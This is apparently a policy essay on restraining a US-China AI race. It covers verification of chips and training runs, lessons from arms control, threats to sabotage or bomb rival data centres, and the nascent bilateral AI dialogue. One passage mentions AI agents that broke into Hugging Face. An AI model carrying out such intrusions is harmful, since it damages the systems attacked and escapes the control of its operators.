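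Even a perfect agreement among American companies to slow down would leave out the Chinese ones. The American companies could still slow down moderately for a while before the Chinese companies caught up. After that, China would have to hold back too, or the American companies would have to speed up again.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement between the United States and China could cover both sets of companies, but it would have to make racing in secret worth less than complying. In the earlier game for two states, with the value of losing at 0.2, mutual restraint was worth 0.57, racing alone 0.736 and a race by both 0.36. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early, after which both states race. Cheating is then worth 0.736 − 0.376*d*, so a state does better by complying if *d* is above about 44 percent.

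Inspection that misses more than half of all cheating could therefore be enough to deter it, if those numbers are roughly right. A government that believes the dominance claim is harder to deter. If it sees losing the race as worth nothing, the required chance of detection rises to 58 percent. Inspectors also have to catch the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead, so discovering it two years later may be useless.

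Chips are probably the easiest thing to count. Few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number, then visit data centres to check that a random sample of chips were where their owners said. They would have more trouble tracing chips that smugglers or dealers had already moved. A developer might not need a large hidden stock to keep up, because a follower like Moonshot can match a frontier model with much less compute.

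Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory.

Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what the chips are doing. A developer might claim to be serving customers while it trains a forbidden model. Inspectors could require it to save copies of each model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data it used in between. They could then rerun the training for a random sample of intervals and check whether they got the same weights. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false, checking 50 intervals would have a 92 percent chance of exposing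 at least one. But this would test only the records for declared chips, and a developer would be very unlikely to let a foreign inspector take its weights away. The two countries would need a secure computer that both trusted to run the check without leaking anything.

The two countries could also build monitoring into the chips. China would have good reason to distrust monitoring in American chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese ones. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing any.

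Inspectors cannot count improvements in algorithms. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could use the same compute to train a model that would once have taken nine times as much. The two governments would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on compute just to hold capability steady, and they would have to agree on how fast.

Inspections can also produce false alarms. If the chance of one is 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one within a year is 46 percent. The agreement wouldn't last long if every false alarm ended it, so the two sides would need somewhere to discuss suspicious findings before either reacted. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission for this purpose in the 1970s.

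### What past arms control suggests

Rival governments have mostly agreed to limits they could check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on inspections. The first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Washington and Moscow did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

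The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which included the Sverdlovsk anthrax laboratory. AI needs large, visible sites, as missiles do, but its research, like biological research, can serve a hospital or an army. An AI agreement that relied on promises about research would probably fare no better than the convention.

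Limits can also shift competition to areas they don't cover. After the naval treaty of 1922 restricted battleships, the great powers competed to build bigger and better cruisers. A limit on compute would similarly encourage developers to work harder on algorithms. The race might still slow overall, since developers need chips to test their ideas.

Most of this experience comes from Washington and Moscow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) reports that China and the United States have neither an arms control agreement nor measures to reduce nuclear risk. It estimates China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and projects that it will reach 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, never covered China and expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control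 in China*.

China has traditionally said it won't negotiate over nuclear weapons until the two larger powers have made deep cuts. It held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also quotes Trump as saying China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it halted its own build-up.

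Beijing could well take the same view of AI. If both countries slowed down equally, China would be agreeing to remain second. A common ceiling on capability would be fairer to China, because its developers could keep advancing until they reached it, but Washington would dislike losing its lead. The United States might have to offer something in return for China's agreement, such as licensed chips in data centres open to inspectors.

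Xi's position on nuclear talks may be softening. His statement before the November meeting with Trump and Putin did not repeat the demand that cuts come first, and the three leaders announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set out no steps for limiting or managing the weapons, so this is a small sign at best.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers could restrain one another without an agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has little to gain from racing ahead. Spies or hackers might begin by secretly spoiling a training run. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, and eventually bomb them.

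The name recalls mutually assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence requires less of the governments that use it. They threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. A government that relies on sabotage has to strike first, before its rival's AI becomes too powerful, on evidence that may be unclear. It has to know what is happening inside a foreign laboratory and judge when the work there is advanced enough to justify an attack. If AI improved rapidly in an existing data centre, satellite photographs would show nothing new.

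Sabotage also has to work. The Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have created, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. AI might be even harder to stop, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and resume work once it has enough chips. Sabotage could still delay the work by months, which might be long enough for negotiations if the victim was willing to talk.

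The main objection to an attack is that it could start a war. In the same game, suppose a rival is racing alone and is too far ahead to catch. If the value of losing is 0.2, a state that does nothing gets 0.224. A successful attack restores mutual restraint, and the state gets 0.57. If the attack starts a war as bad as an AI disaster, the state gets 0. If it fails without starting a war, the state still gets 0.224. With a 30 percent chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below about 46 percent. If the value of losing is 0.8, that limit drops to about 9 percent.

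The threat to bomb is most believable from a government terrified of losing the race, and such a government would take extreme risks to carry it out. A government that could accept defeat would be safer to deal with, but its rival might reasonably doubt that it would bomb anything.

To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to state in advance which actions would bring which responses, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. They also see a role for inspections. These measures would help, but governments able to agree on inspections and red lines might also be able to agree on limits on AI development, which would leave much less need for the threat of bombing.

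### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence".

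On 10 November, Bessent described more specific plans. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next exchange was due that month, on 27 November according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. An announced date doesn't show that the meeting took place or achieved anything.

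Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced broad promises. By China's account, these included more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither leader publicly committed to a slower pace.

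Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives it the attention of powerful officials who meet regularly, but also exposes it to trade disputes. China has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions, and it dropped the 2023 nuclear talks over an unrelated dispute.

The two governments could make the dialogue more concrete by discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the "Regulation Sacrifice", proposed in a November essay for Caixin that this be the next topic. If the two governments settled on similar duties, each could enforce them on its own companies without letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Each would still want some evidence that the other was enforcing them.

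### Incident channels, shared research and human control

A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other can keep one from mistaking an accident for an attack. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't change the rewards of racing, but it can make each side a little less suspicious, which matters when even a small chance that a rival is racing makes restraint look foolish.

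A hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China would work only if one government admits the incident and the other answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and companies would have to tell their governments about embarrassing failures quickly enough for a warning to be useful.

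The American and Chinese armed forces already review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Officers from both countries did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a working group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Regular reviews like these could be a useful model for AI because officials can revise the rules as they learn what goes wrong.

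Shared safety research can give both countries better precautions without either having to trust the other's promises. Work on stopping terrorists from misusing AI is a good place to start, since neither government wants an epidemic. After unofficial talks between American and Chinese biosecurity experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing biology in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). Research on making AI more reliable is harder to share, because it can also make a rival's AI more useful.

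In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to all major military operations. According to VOA, no written statement from their Shenzhen meeting included that commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems.

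The Czech article also asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether somebody would have to confirm each strike. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's target list may take part in the decision but have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

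The narrower nuclear promise is easier to believe, even though outsiders can't inspect a country's launch procedures, because no leader gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war without permission. A government might still be tempted to break the promise if it feared that an attack would destroy its command system before anyone could respond. The promise wouldn't slow AI development, but it would make the race less dangerous.

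### Whether either government would hold back

Sceptics in Washington expect Beijing to sign an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, and the Chinese state can give its companies secret orders. But an agreement wouldn't have to rely on China's good faith. In the game above, it needed inspectors with a somewhat better than even chance of catching a cheat in time, even if both governments believed that losing was worth nothing. A secret Chinese project would also have to take scarce chips from declared projects. The sceptics have a stronger case about small sites and better algorithms, which inspectors might well miss.

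Chinese sceptics can point to just as much evidence that Washington won't slow down. Trump repeated after the Shenzhen meeting that whoever wins the race wins, and his government keeps tightening the chip restrictions. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but that is not the administration's policy.

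American policy can change, sometimes under the same president. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it four years later to eliminate a whole class of missiles. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a deal and accepted intrusive inspections. Trump says that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. As a first step, the two governments could test whether this is true by having their experts examine the same models and compare results, which would not require either country to delay a model.
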